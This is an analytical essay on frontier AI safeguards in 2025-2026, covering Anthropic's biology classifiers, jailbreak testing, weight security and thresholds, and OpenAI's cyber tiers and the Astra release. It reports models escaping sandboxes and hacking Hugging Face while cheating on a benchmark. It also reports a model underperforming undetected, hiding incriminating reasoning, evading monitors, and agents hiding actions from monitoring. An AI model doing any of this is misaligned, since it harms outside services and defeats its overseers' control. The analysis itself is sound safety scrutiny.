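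Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. Anthropic used the cases to improve its safeguards and, where appropriate, passed information to the authorities and other companies. WDBO reports that unnamed actors had tried to use Anthropic's models for research that could have led to biological weapons, and that someone had asked Claude for help making a virus more harmful. The cases show that people attempt this and that enforcement catches some of them. Nobody can calculate the share caught from these cases, because Anthropic can't count the attempts it didn't notice.

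### What the filters stop and what they cost

Anthropic's classifiers have a "safety margin", a band of harmless or low-risk requests that they block because these resemble dangerous ones. Anthropic deliberately made this band wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting that more questions would be wrongly blocked. It acknowledged at release that it had put coverage ahead of precision so that it could launch the model sooner. One user, Zvi, complains that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sets off the filters, though this is his impression and not a measurement.

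The most recent detailed figures come from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a stronger version of the filters that uses less compute. A linear probe, a very simple classifier, reads the main model's internal activity during every exchange. It passes suspicious exchanges to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Most conversations never reach the second stage, so the system can use a better classifier there without needing the extra compute for every exchange.

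The earlier figures come from a January 2025 paper by Sharma and colleagues on the original Constitutional Classifiers. They are from different tests, so only the general direction is comparable.

| | January 2026 version | January 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Testers found about 0.005 high-risk weaknesses per thousand queries | Successful attacks in an automated test fell from 86% to 4.4% |
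| Added computing | 3.5% of what the previous generation of filters added | 23.7% |
| Refusals | 0.05% of real users' queries | An extra 0.38% of real users' queries |

If the previous generation of filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, the newer one would add less than 1%. This makes *C* in the decision rule very small for most users, so the filters would be worth using even if the probability of danger were low.

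However, the overall refusal rate can be low even if biologists are refused often. If 1% of queries were about biology and every refusal fell on one of them, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that 5% of biology queries were refused. A company could show the effect on working biologists much better by reporting their refusal rate separately.

The resistance figures also need careful reading. In the 2026 tests, nobody found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. A jailbreak that got full answers to six would not count, though it would meet Anthropic's definition elsewhere of a "highly effective" universal jailbreak, which is one that works for the majority of questions in a domain. One serious weakness in roughly 200,000 queries is an impressive rate, but the queries were not independent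 attempts. Testers learn from their failures, and so would an attacker, who needs to succeed only once and may then share the method.

None of these figures apply when a company does not run its filters. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had not covered a large set of contractor conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* considers this the most serious matter in that month's Risk Report. Contractors are easier to identify than anonymous customers, and nearly all the chats were presumably harmless. But no bug bounty would have found the problem, because participants attack filters that are switched on. To find such gaps, somebody has to check every route by which people reach the model.

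### Letting biologists through

A vaccine researcher and a terrorist may ask the same question, so a classifier that uses only the text must treat them alike. Trusted access partly solves this by using information about the person. Since 2025, Anthropic has offered exemptions from some classifiers to organizations it already works with, after checking that they are legitimate, have basic security and have followed its rules in the past. It monitors these organizations and can switch the classifiers back on.

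In June 2026, Anthropic extended this idea to a whole model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes them as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5, which has additional filters for advanced biology research. Anthropic at first gave Mythos 5, without some of those safeguards, only to a few trusted partners who defend important software. It also planned a separate program for vetted users with specific beneficial projects in biology.

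When the biology filters stop a request to Fable 5 in Anthropic's own applications, a weaker model answers it instead. That model was originally Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a later switch to Opus 5. A student with an innocent question therefore usually still gets a good answer, which makes the wide safety margin easier to justify. Users of other developers' software built on Fable 5 get a refusal unless the developer has set up this fallback.

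The fallback removes only the extra help that the stronger model could give. Anthropic also treats Opus 5 as able to help with known weapons, so that model still needs its own filters. Vetting favours established institutions over a good scientist at a small or unfamiliar one, and an approved laboratory may employ someone with bad intentions. Keeping the exemption narrow and continuing to monitor it reduce the risk of misuse by approved users, but do little for good scientists at lesser-known institutions.

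### Protecting the weights

None of these safeguards work if someone steals the model's weights and runs it on other computers. For Opus 4, Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls. Most are ordinary practice at careful companies, such as allowing only approved software on employees' laptops and requiring extra review for changes to sensitive code.

An employee who wants access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. A stolen password alone is therefore not enough to reach the weights, and a dishonest employee has to deceive or recruit a colleague.

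Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. The files are so large that a thief must move far more data than normal work requires. Copying a one-terabyte model would take about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second but three months at 1 megabit per second, which would give the security team much longer to notice. In May 2025, Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected to reach low enough rates only over time. The limits work less well if a thief can compress the files or carry a disk out of the building.

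The company designed ASL-3 security to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, and broad, untargeted attacks by states. It does not claim that the standard would stop a state that specifically targets the company.

### The change of 14 May 2025

Eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that the standard had to protect against. The earlier policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The revised footnote excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. An ordinary engineer with no government ties could meet this definition.

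Greenblatt (2025), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, welcomed the new protections but objected to "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" so that Anthropic could meet its own requirements. Anthropic called the change a "minor revision" and listed it in its public record of policy changes. It also promised to keep strengthening its protection against insiders as it prepared for higher security levels.

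How minor the revision was depends on how many employees could request access. If only a dozen could, the standard still covered almost everyone, but it excluded the people best placed to steal the model. Those employees still needed a second person's approval, but Anthropic no longer had to show that its protections would be enough to stop them from stealing it. Greenblatt's criticism of the timing is convincing either way, because an if-then commitment loses much of its value if the company can redefine the safeguard just before it becomes due.

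The standard is also ambiguous about the cloud companies whose machines run Anthropic's models. Anthropic requires these companies to have equivalent controls, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether a cloud company's engineer counts as an insider the standard doesn't cover or as an attacker it must stop.

### Why Anthropic treats its 2026 models as CB-1

By 2026, Anthropic was applying safeguards for known weapons almost by default. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 passes CB-1, but the model gave experts specific, usable information that would save them substantial time. The model scored 56% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about two and a half times the expert average. It scored 77% and 91% on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic considers any score above 80% on them notable.

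The 77% score was slightly lower than the older Mythos Preview's. Anthropic traced the drop to shorter answers that left out small steps the graders rewarded, and did not think the model had become less capable. This explanation is plausible, and it shows that a single score near a cut-off is weak evidence of a model's capability. Anthropic had not ruled out CB-1 for weaker models, so it would have needed compelling evidence to treat Mythos 5 as below CB-1.

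The company's wording can hide the remaining doubt. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic "judge[s]" that the model has CB-1 capabilities. In its public summary of the same model, Anthropic (2026) again says that it is difficult to be sure about any model, and that the company treats this one conservatively. The safeguards are the same either way, but a reader of the first statement might wrongly believe that somebody had confirmed the danger.

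### How Anthropic excludes CB-2

Anthropic had much more conflicting evidence about the stricter CB-2 threshold, which covers novel weapons. The strongest sign of danger in Mythos 5 came from an earlier version of the crop-protection exercise that the company later repeated with Mythos 5.1. Six biologists, three of them plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists, each worked with an expert in using AI models. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility.

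Anthropic took this as a sign that the model might let generalists replace top specialists on some tasks. But if all six teams were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by chance in one out of five such exercises. In the September exercise, the specialists finished slightly ahead. Graders estimated that the June plans, which the teams produced in 16 hours, would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. This suggests a large gain in speed, but the June exercise had no comparison group either.

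Other results pointed towards CB-2. In a test of RNA sequence design, one of Mythos 5's eight attempts beat the best of 57 skilled human participants. Its predictions about a harmless virus used in gene therapy stayed accurate even when Anthropic gave it misleading training data, which had made earlier models less accurate. Several experts reported that it did work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant.

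Anthropic ruled out CB-2 mainly because the model was poor at open-ended invention and strategy. The model recombined published knowledge well but rarely proposed anything reviewers considered new. It also carried out plans after noticing flaws in them, and it underestimated how errors add up over a long project. In another trial, five three-person teams planned a catastrophic attack with the model's help, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic did not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory before release, so it had no direct evidence of whether any would work.

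Some of Anthropic's supporting arguments are weaker. It points out that getting the best results from the model takes scientific skill, experience with AI and several attempts. That is reassuring about novices, but CB-2 concerns a well-funded team that could hire people with these skills. Anthropic also expects better tools and prompts to reduce some of the observed faults, such as invented citations.

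The wording of the threshold also matters. CB-2 depends on whether a model can replace a scarce specialist. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not in most areas, but that it could probably speed up a team that already had experts and materially raise its chance of success. A model can therefore make a novel weapon considerably more likely without crossing CB-2. Anthropic revised this threshold on 26 May 2026, two weeks before releasing the model, to match the feared scenario more closely. The new wording may well be better, but changing it so close to a borderline decision invites the same suspicion as the insider footnote did a year earlier.

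Anthropic added the filters for advanced biology to Fable 5 even though it had concluded that the model was below CB-2. This was a sensible response to a close call, because the filters reduce the danger from ordinary users whichever side of the threshold the model is on. They do not protect against theft, and Anthropic thought a highly capable state that made a determined attempt could have a "significant chance" of gaining access to the unprotected biological abilities of Mythos 5. It did not believe that states were making this a priority, and rated the overall risk from novel weapons as low but higher than for any earlier model.

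The decisions for later models followed the same pattern:

| Model and release date in 2026 | CB-1 | CB-2 | Biological safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Treated as reached | Not reached, but a close judgement | Weapons filters and limits on advanced biology for Fable 5; vetted access to Mythos 5 |
| Opus 5, July | Treated as reached | Not reached | Weapons filters |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September | Treated as reached | Not reached, "with some uncertainty" | As for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
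| Opus 5.5, September | Treated as reached | Not reached | As for Fable 5 |
| Sonnet 5.5, September, and Haiku 5.5, October | Treated as reached | Not reached | As for Opus 5 |

Anthropic based its assessment of Opus 5.5 on the model's similarity to Mythos 5.1 and on expert testers, who found that it had not overcome the older model's weaknesses. Opus 5.5 struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented research because it had relied on abstracts. Users who were not experts in the field did not notice its scientific errors. These are good reasons to doubt that it could replace a specialist, though better elicitation could weaken them.

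Anthropic cleared the smaller models partly by comparing them with the larger ones. It used only automated tests to check whether Haiku 5.5 could help with known weapons, and reasoned that a model less capable than several others below CB-2 must be below it too. This approach saves effort and is usually sound, but it could fail if a small model were unusually good at one critical step. Haiku 5.5 did beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of the RNA test, but it struggled to turn its predictions into new designs, so the comparison probably holds here.

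### When the developer publishes the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of these safeguards. Users can run the model on their own computers without the filters, and the developer cannot monitor them, close their accounts or fix jailbreaks. The model may still refuse dangerous requests because of its training, but further training can remove this behavior. In a footnote to its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic acknowledges that passing the required tests against misuse might be difficult or impossible for a model with public weights.

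The developer therefore has to rule out the dangerous capability before release by testing what the model could do if an attacker retrained it. OpenAI did this before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained the larger model to perform as well as possible on dangerous biology tasks, gave it web browsing, and concluded that it still did not reach High. This kind of test is much more informative than checking whether the released version refuses dangerous requests, but people can keep improving a published model for years.

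A developer could also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model can provide less dangerous information once its refusals are bypassed or removed. An attacker might then have to supply the missing knowledge, which would be hard for a novice but easier for a well-resourced team. The approach is therefore more promising for CB-1 than for CB-2.

If assessors cannot rule out that a model could help make biological weapons, the developer can keep the weights private and offer the model through a filtered service. The developer can still publish the weights later. Once a capable model's weights are public, the remaining safeguards have to work outside the model, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, and they must work equally well whichever model the buyer has used.

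## Safeguards for AI models that might carry out severe cyberattacks

Anthropic's filters for advanced biology mostly inconvenience biologists, but filters against hacking affect a much larger group because the people who protect software look for the same flaws as attackers and use similar methods. A defender often has to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, to show that the flaw is worth fixing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security specialists, wrote exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), OpenAI had sent the maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed repairs and was still working on others. A criminal could use an exploit just as effectively until the maintainers repair the flaw and users install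 the update.

An AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task on its own, can also break into a computer that nobody told it to attack. A filter that looks for bad intentions in the user won't stop this. The danger begins before release, because developers train and test agents on hacking tasks inside their own networks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development for models at its Critical tier, even if the company never plans to release them.

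Dangerous cyber capabilities are easier to confirm than biological ones. Evaluators can let a model attempt a complete attack on an isolated copy of a real system and see whether it succeeds, though this is safe only if the copy stays isolated. They can't run a similar test for a biological weapon, which helps explain why Anthropic still finds it hard to say whether its models cross CB-1. Doubt about whether a model crosses a cyber threshold may therefore last only weeks.

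### High by default

Before OpenAI released a model that might pose a High cyber risk, it decided how to handle that uncertainty. Bloomberg's *Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (2025) reported in December that the company was assuming its new models could pose this level of risk. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, the company trained its models to refuse clear abuse while helping with defence and teaching. It also monitored its products for suspicious activity, and could respond by blocking an answer, passing the request to a less capable model, or acting against the account.

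This assumption means that OpenAI does not have to argue over whether each model is just above or just below the threshold. It is practical because OpenAI can still release a model in the High tier. If OpenAI had assumed that every new model was Critical, it would have had to halt development each time until it had specified stronger safeguards.

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, became the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model met the High threshold, but could not rule it out.

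The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, soon alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. The High cyber tier calls for safeguards against a misaligned model as well as against misuse, and the group argued that the misalignment safeguards were missing. If so, OpenAI had also violated SB 53, which requires developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

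OpenAI's interpretation makes some sense, since a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to do damage unnoticed. But the company used different standards of evidence for hacking and autonomy. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out a dangerous hacking ability, yet for long-range autonomy it accepted indirect tests that had not detected it. If OpenAI had needed to rule out long-range autonomy too, it might have had to add the missing safeguards.

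### Handpicked users for Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give only a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, because it was worried about the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes Anthropic as the first AI company to limit a new model's release in this way.

Anthropic's policy had no firm cyber threshold, so no test result required the company to restrict the model, but it did so anyway. A company can evidently take a strong precaution without a formal tier, but outsiders then had no published standard for judging whether the restriction was necessary or when it should end.

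Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Readies Rollout of New Cyber Model as Industry Shifts to Defense* (2026) compares how companies now handle such models to how weapons are handled. It also reports that, according to leading security experts, models could now cripple power grids or financial systems on their own. A restricted release is weak evidence for that claim, because a cautious company would also restrict a model whose abilities it was unsure about.

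OpenAI offered access to many more people. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published a week after the Mythos announcement, expanded OpenAI's program to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. It also introduced a version of GPT-5.4 trained to be more permissive about security work.

The risk of misuse grows with the number of users. Suppose each approved account has a 0.1% chance per year of being stolen. The chance that at least one is stolen in a year is about 5% with 50 accounts and over 99% with 5,000. But thousands of defenders can repair far more software than fifty can. A small access program can rely mainly on choosing its members well, whereas a large one has to assume that somebody will steal an account and needs monitoring that catches this quickly.

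### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, along with four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI said it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. They were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark and used at least three previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems.

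OpenAI had run the test without its usual safeguards and relied on a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept the models off the internet (Business Standard, *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*). The company later tested the safeguards its public products had at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the breach. This may be true, but it offers little reassurance about future tests. Evaluators have to switch off refusals to find out what a model can do, so they will often run the most dangerous version of a model with the fewest protections.

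Epoch AI argues that the models' ability to do this should not have surprised anyone, because earlier benchmarks and expert assessments had pointed to it. The models' decision to use the ability was the more important discovery. OpenAI still placed GPT-5.6 Sol in its High tier in August, although Sol had taken part in an attack that used unknown flaws in real systems without human direction, which sounds a lot like the Critical tier. One could fairly reply that the unreleased model may have done the hardest parts, or that the systems attacked were not the "many" well-defended critical systems in OpenAI's definition. But the second reply shows how much a rating can depend on a vague word, even when everyone agrees on what the model did.

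In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It had focused its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools.

### Astra in August

Astra was not involved in the breach. OpenAI evaluated the model in early August, concluded on the evening of the 6th that it could not rule out a Critical level of capability, and announced this the next day. The stricter controls then applied to all work on the model. They included isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, encrypted weights, and software that monitored the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting).

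OpenAI already required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol used tools during training or evaluation. For Astra, it extended this requirement to all tool use. Work that could not yet meet the new requirements stopped, and OpenAI reported on 18 August that a significant number of these workloads had still not resumed. It moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which was sensible because the company needed that work to decide what to do with the model.

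Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing progress on its own model because of cyber concerns. Axios also reports that an OpenAI employee told a security conference earlier that week that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". The Hugging Face breach had already given OpenAI a reason to slow down, so it is hard to tell how much of Astra's delay was due to the threshold.

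### From doubt to designation

OpenAI next looked for evidence that would settle the question. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. That score doesn't show how much harder a test Astra could pass, and its training data might have included some of the answers.

The company therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and needed far less text. During the test, it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

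A test on twenty flaws would have been far too small to rule out a dangerous ability, but by this stage it was useful mainly for confirming one. A working attack on an unknown flaw is hard to explain as luck, unlike a high score on a multiple-choice virology test, which lucky guesses can inflate.

Finally, experts directed Astra at a well-defended browser and operating system, and in both it found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. This evidence comes closest to the wording of the Critical threshold. OpenAI had to generalize from a few products to "many" critical systems, but this was reasonable because browsers and operating systems are among the most closely examined software in the world. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold.

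### The safeguards on the released model

OpenAI released Astra two days later. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. Access would then expand through Daybreak Blue, the part of OpenAI's access program meant for defenders. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) and the company's earlier announcement compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
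|---|---|---|
| Refusals when testers use jailbreaks to request forbidden cyber help | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attempts to attack off-limits systems, in tests modelled on the Hugging Face breach | 56% of tests | None |
| Flags for more serious misaligned behavior, in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks | Baseline | About half as many |

The share of jailbreak requests that the model did not refuse fell from 41% to 8.5%. These requests use deliberate tricks, so the model should refuse a larger share of plainly malicious requests. Still, an attacker with ten independent tricks that each worked 8.5% of the time would have a 59% chance that at least one succeeded. A single failure to refuse is potentially more dangerous in cyber than in biology because the attacker could see at once which exploit worked, although a large attack would usually still require many steps.

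OpenAI combines refusals with classifiers that check for misuse during a conversation, and it looks for further signs of misuse afterwards. If an account seems risky, the model refuses a wider range of requests, and monitoring covers more of the user's earlier activity. This helps against an attacker who splits a harmful project into several innocent-looking conversations.

Simple detectors guard against the model's own actions by checking its internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. Together, the detectors and investigators add roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored activity needs. For customers, the system automatically stops actions that might be unauthorized.

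In OpenAI's research environment, the response described in August could be much slower. The company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and staff then had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so an agent could have continued for about an hour. By November, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome, OpenAI had a "Control Room" that could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This shortens the last step, but staff may still need time to decide whether to give the order.

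OpenAI acknowledged another weakness in the monitoring when it released Astra. The model is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. It could underperform undetected when testers told it to, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It has seen no evidence that the model hides secret messages in ordinary text.

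These results don't cast doubt on the Critical rating, because a model can't fake a working exploit even if it can hide an ability. They matter more for the claim that Astra is well aligned. Astra didn't try to attack off-limits systems, which is encouraging, but this would be more convincing if its chain of thought reliably showed why it held back. The ability to underperform unnoticed will also be a serious problem if OpenAI ever wants to show that a later model is below a threshold.

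### What the safeguards cost defenders

OpenAI warned that its checks might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks that have nothing to do with security. Longer tasks are more likely to be interrupted because each step could trigger a false alarm. If the monitor wrongly stopped one step in a thousand, a task with 10 steps would have a 1% chance of an interruption, compared with 39% for a task with 500 steps. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, a user may be able to review the action and continue, but in software that connects directly to the model, the task stops.

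Access limits can prevent defensive work as well as delay it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses. Vetted users also faced many refusals. In a test of attacks on remote systems, Astra with Daybreak Blue access refused every task, while GPT-6 Cyber later completed 95% of them. The difference probably reflects OpenAI's access rules more than the models' abilities, since Astra did not attempt the tasks.

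The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report in which some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. This complaint is strongest for attacks that open models can already handle. But the hardest attacks may still require a model like Astra, and for those the limits could give defenders an advantage if OpenAI approves the defenders quickly enough.

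That advantage would be temporary. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Action Plan* says the most advanced cyber capabilities are unlikely to stay with a few American companies for long. A restricted release is therefore most useful if defenders fix important software before other developers catch up.

Fixes can be slow to reach users even after they have been written. When OpenAI tested its own defences after a security incident in September, it found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The maintainers had corrected the underlying mistake in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They released one only after OpenAI told them about the danger.

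In the decision rule from earlier, the damage from attacks that defenders could have prevented belongs on the cost side. If this damage is *D*, a safeguard is worthwhile only if

*p* × *L* × *r* > *C* + *D*.

In the invented example, the filters were worthwhile if the probability of danger was above 3.75%. If they also kept defenders from preventing $0.5 billion in losses a year, the break-even probability would rise to 10%. Trusted access reduces *D* while keeping the filters for everyone else, so it is more valuable in cybersecurity than a simple comparison of harmful and harmless requests would suggest.

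OpenAI tried to reduce this drawback in two ways. When it released Astra, it committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and technical support for organizations that protect critical services, according to The Standard's *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefense effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). In November, it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rates as Critical, for selected customers of Daybreak Red. Daybreak Red is the part of the program for authorized attacks on a customer's own systems.

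The early results support the case for giving defenders such models. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity, even though Firefox developers had already used several generations of leading AI models to strengthen it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that Mozilla had released fixes for many of these flaws. According to The Vanguard USA, another outlet reported that the software's owners had patched all the flaws OpenAI mentioned, but this is hard to reconcile with the more cautious accounts of the Firefox and Linux work.

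OpenAI also measured whether its cyber models stay within the limits of an authorized test. Without special instructions, GPT-5.6 Cyber avoided attacking an off-limits service 94.49% of the time, and GPT-6 Cyber did so 99.93% of the time. In 10,000 such tests, violations would fall from about 551 to 7. However, GPT-6 Cyber's training reportedly included a simulation of the Hugging Face breach, so the result may overstate how well the model would behave in a less familiar situation.

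### Pauses after incidents

OpenAI stopped work several times between July and October. Only one of these decisions followed from doubt about a capability threshold:

| What stopped | Reason | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which models could execute code or use the internet | Hugging Face breach in July | OpenAI checked each workload before it resumed |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Hugging Face breach | Resumed after two weeks |
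| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Stronger security and alignment requirements after the breach | Restarted on 28 August |
| Astra work that did not meet the stricter controls | OpenAI could not rule out Critical on 7 August | Workloads could resume once they met the controls |
| Training and internal use of the most capable models | A model in training reached the internet on 20 September | Resumed on 1 October |

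After a model escapes, the company knows that escape is possible and can study how it happened and repair the weakness. But the company then has to decide whether other weaknesses remain, which again means trying to rule them out.

In September, an OpenAI model used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training for 11 days and set teams of AI agents to look for other ways out. The agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still had a limited connection to the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training without internet access.

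Removing the connection was better than repairing only the original error, because it also protects against some flaws that nobody has found. OpenAI concluded from its search only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so a more difficult route might exist.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a pilot review by two outside evaluators, METR and the AI safety organization Redwood Research. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this by late October. By then, OpenAI had also told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

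### Whether the Critical threshold restrains OpenAI

OpenAI started to strengthen its safeguards on 7 August, 27 days before it released Astra. It confirmed the model's Critical rating only two days before the release, so if it had waited for confirmation, it would have spent most of that time developing a Critical model under weaker controls. Precautionary safeguards are meant to prevent this. Starting early also shortens the wait after confirmation, so the two-day gap does not mean that the rating made no difference.

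The threshold was also more than symbolic, because it had consequences that the Hugging Face breach alone doesn't explain. OpenAI applied its strictest security to Astra, monitored every use of the model with tools, and withheld advanced functions that some customers would presumably have paid for.

However, it is much less clear that the threshold could have stopped the release. OpenAI itself wrote the standard for Critical safeguards, tested the safeguards and decided they were good enough. It announced this decision in the same post as the Critical rating but left many of the details for the system card on the day of release, so outside experts had little chance to challenge the public evidence beforehand. OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House about the delay, but the government was still developing a process for evaluating models before release.

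The September incident gives some reason to doubt OpenAI's judgement. On 28 August, the company restarted its largest training run because its new safety and security requirements were in place. Twenty-three days later, a model in training escaped onto the internet, and the search that followed found many more weaknesses. The problem was in the research environment, so it doesn't show that the safeguards on the public version of Astra failed. But the Critical tier covers development as well as release, and OpenAI had been too confident about development.

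The Astra case is therefore good evidence for acting when a company cannot rule out a danger, but weak evidence that the Critical tier would stop a release the company strongly wanted. The tier would be a firmer limit if OpenAI specified in advance what the safeguards must achieve, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks or a number of escape attempts that must all fail, and let an outside evaluator check the results. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argued that developers should have to provide structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, and described complete safety cases as a goal the company was still working towards.

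## Deciding when to keep, tighten or lift the safeguards

OpenAI was unsure for 25 days whether Astra met its Critical threshold. NIH paused dozens of pathogen projects in mid-2025 because they might be dangerous, and about 17 months later many were still waiting for a decision. One reason for the difference is that OpenAI planned from the start to settle the question with further testing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the August assessment as preliminary, with more evaluations to follow before a final determination. NIH had to wait for a policy that other officials were writing.

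### Four ways a safeguard ends

An exit condition is the date or evidence on which a safeguard is lifted or relaxed. The simplest is a fixed date, such as the end of the 60-day pause that flu researchers set in 2012. The safeguard then lapses unless somebody argues for an extension. But that date may come before anyone has learned more about the danger.

A safeguard can also last until someone completes a review, as the US funding pause of 2014 did. How long it lasts then depends on how fast officials work, and the review may end without settling whether the research was dangerous.

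When Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4, it wrote that it "may remove or adjust" them if it concluded that the model had not passed the capability threshold. The protections therefore depend on the doubt that justified them, but resolving that doubt requires convincing evidence that the model is below the threshold, and negative results like this are the hardest kind to get.

Safeguards stay in place once a capability is confirmed. When OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical, for example, the stricter controls went from a precaution to the normal requirement for that model.

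The main practical difference is that a safeguard with a fixed end date lapses if nobody acts, while the others continue. It is better for a safeguard to continue by default if a mistake could kill millions of people, and to lapse if it is expensive and easy to restore.

A pause can also end while the doubt remains, once a less disruptive safeguard is ready. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI's paused workloads could not resume until staff had moved them to upgraded environments. Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, gave no date. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that the work would stop for "as long as it takes to get there". Ending a pause this way works well because the researchers who want to resume can do the work required.

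### How long the safeguards lasted

| Measure and start | Planned length | Actual length in days | Exit condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause, July 1974 | None, though people expected about a year | About 215 until Asilomar; about 700 until the NIH guidelines | A better assessment of the risks | Most work resumed with containment |
| H5N1 transmission pause, January 2012 | 60 days | About 370 | A date, later replaced by national rules | Work resumed where countries had settled their rules |
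| US funding pause, October 2014 | None | About 1,160 | A new federal policy | Review of individual projects |
| Halt on mirror organisms, December 2024 | None | About 710 by late November 2026 | Compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous | Continues |
| US suspension, May 2025 | Until a new policy, due in 120 days | About 570 by late November 2026 | Agency guidance and an independent review body | Continues |
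| ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | None | 278 until Anthropic rewrote its policy | A finding that the model was below the threshold | Anthropic kept the protections for later models |
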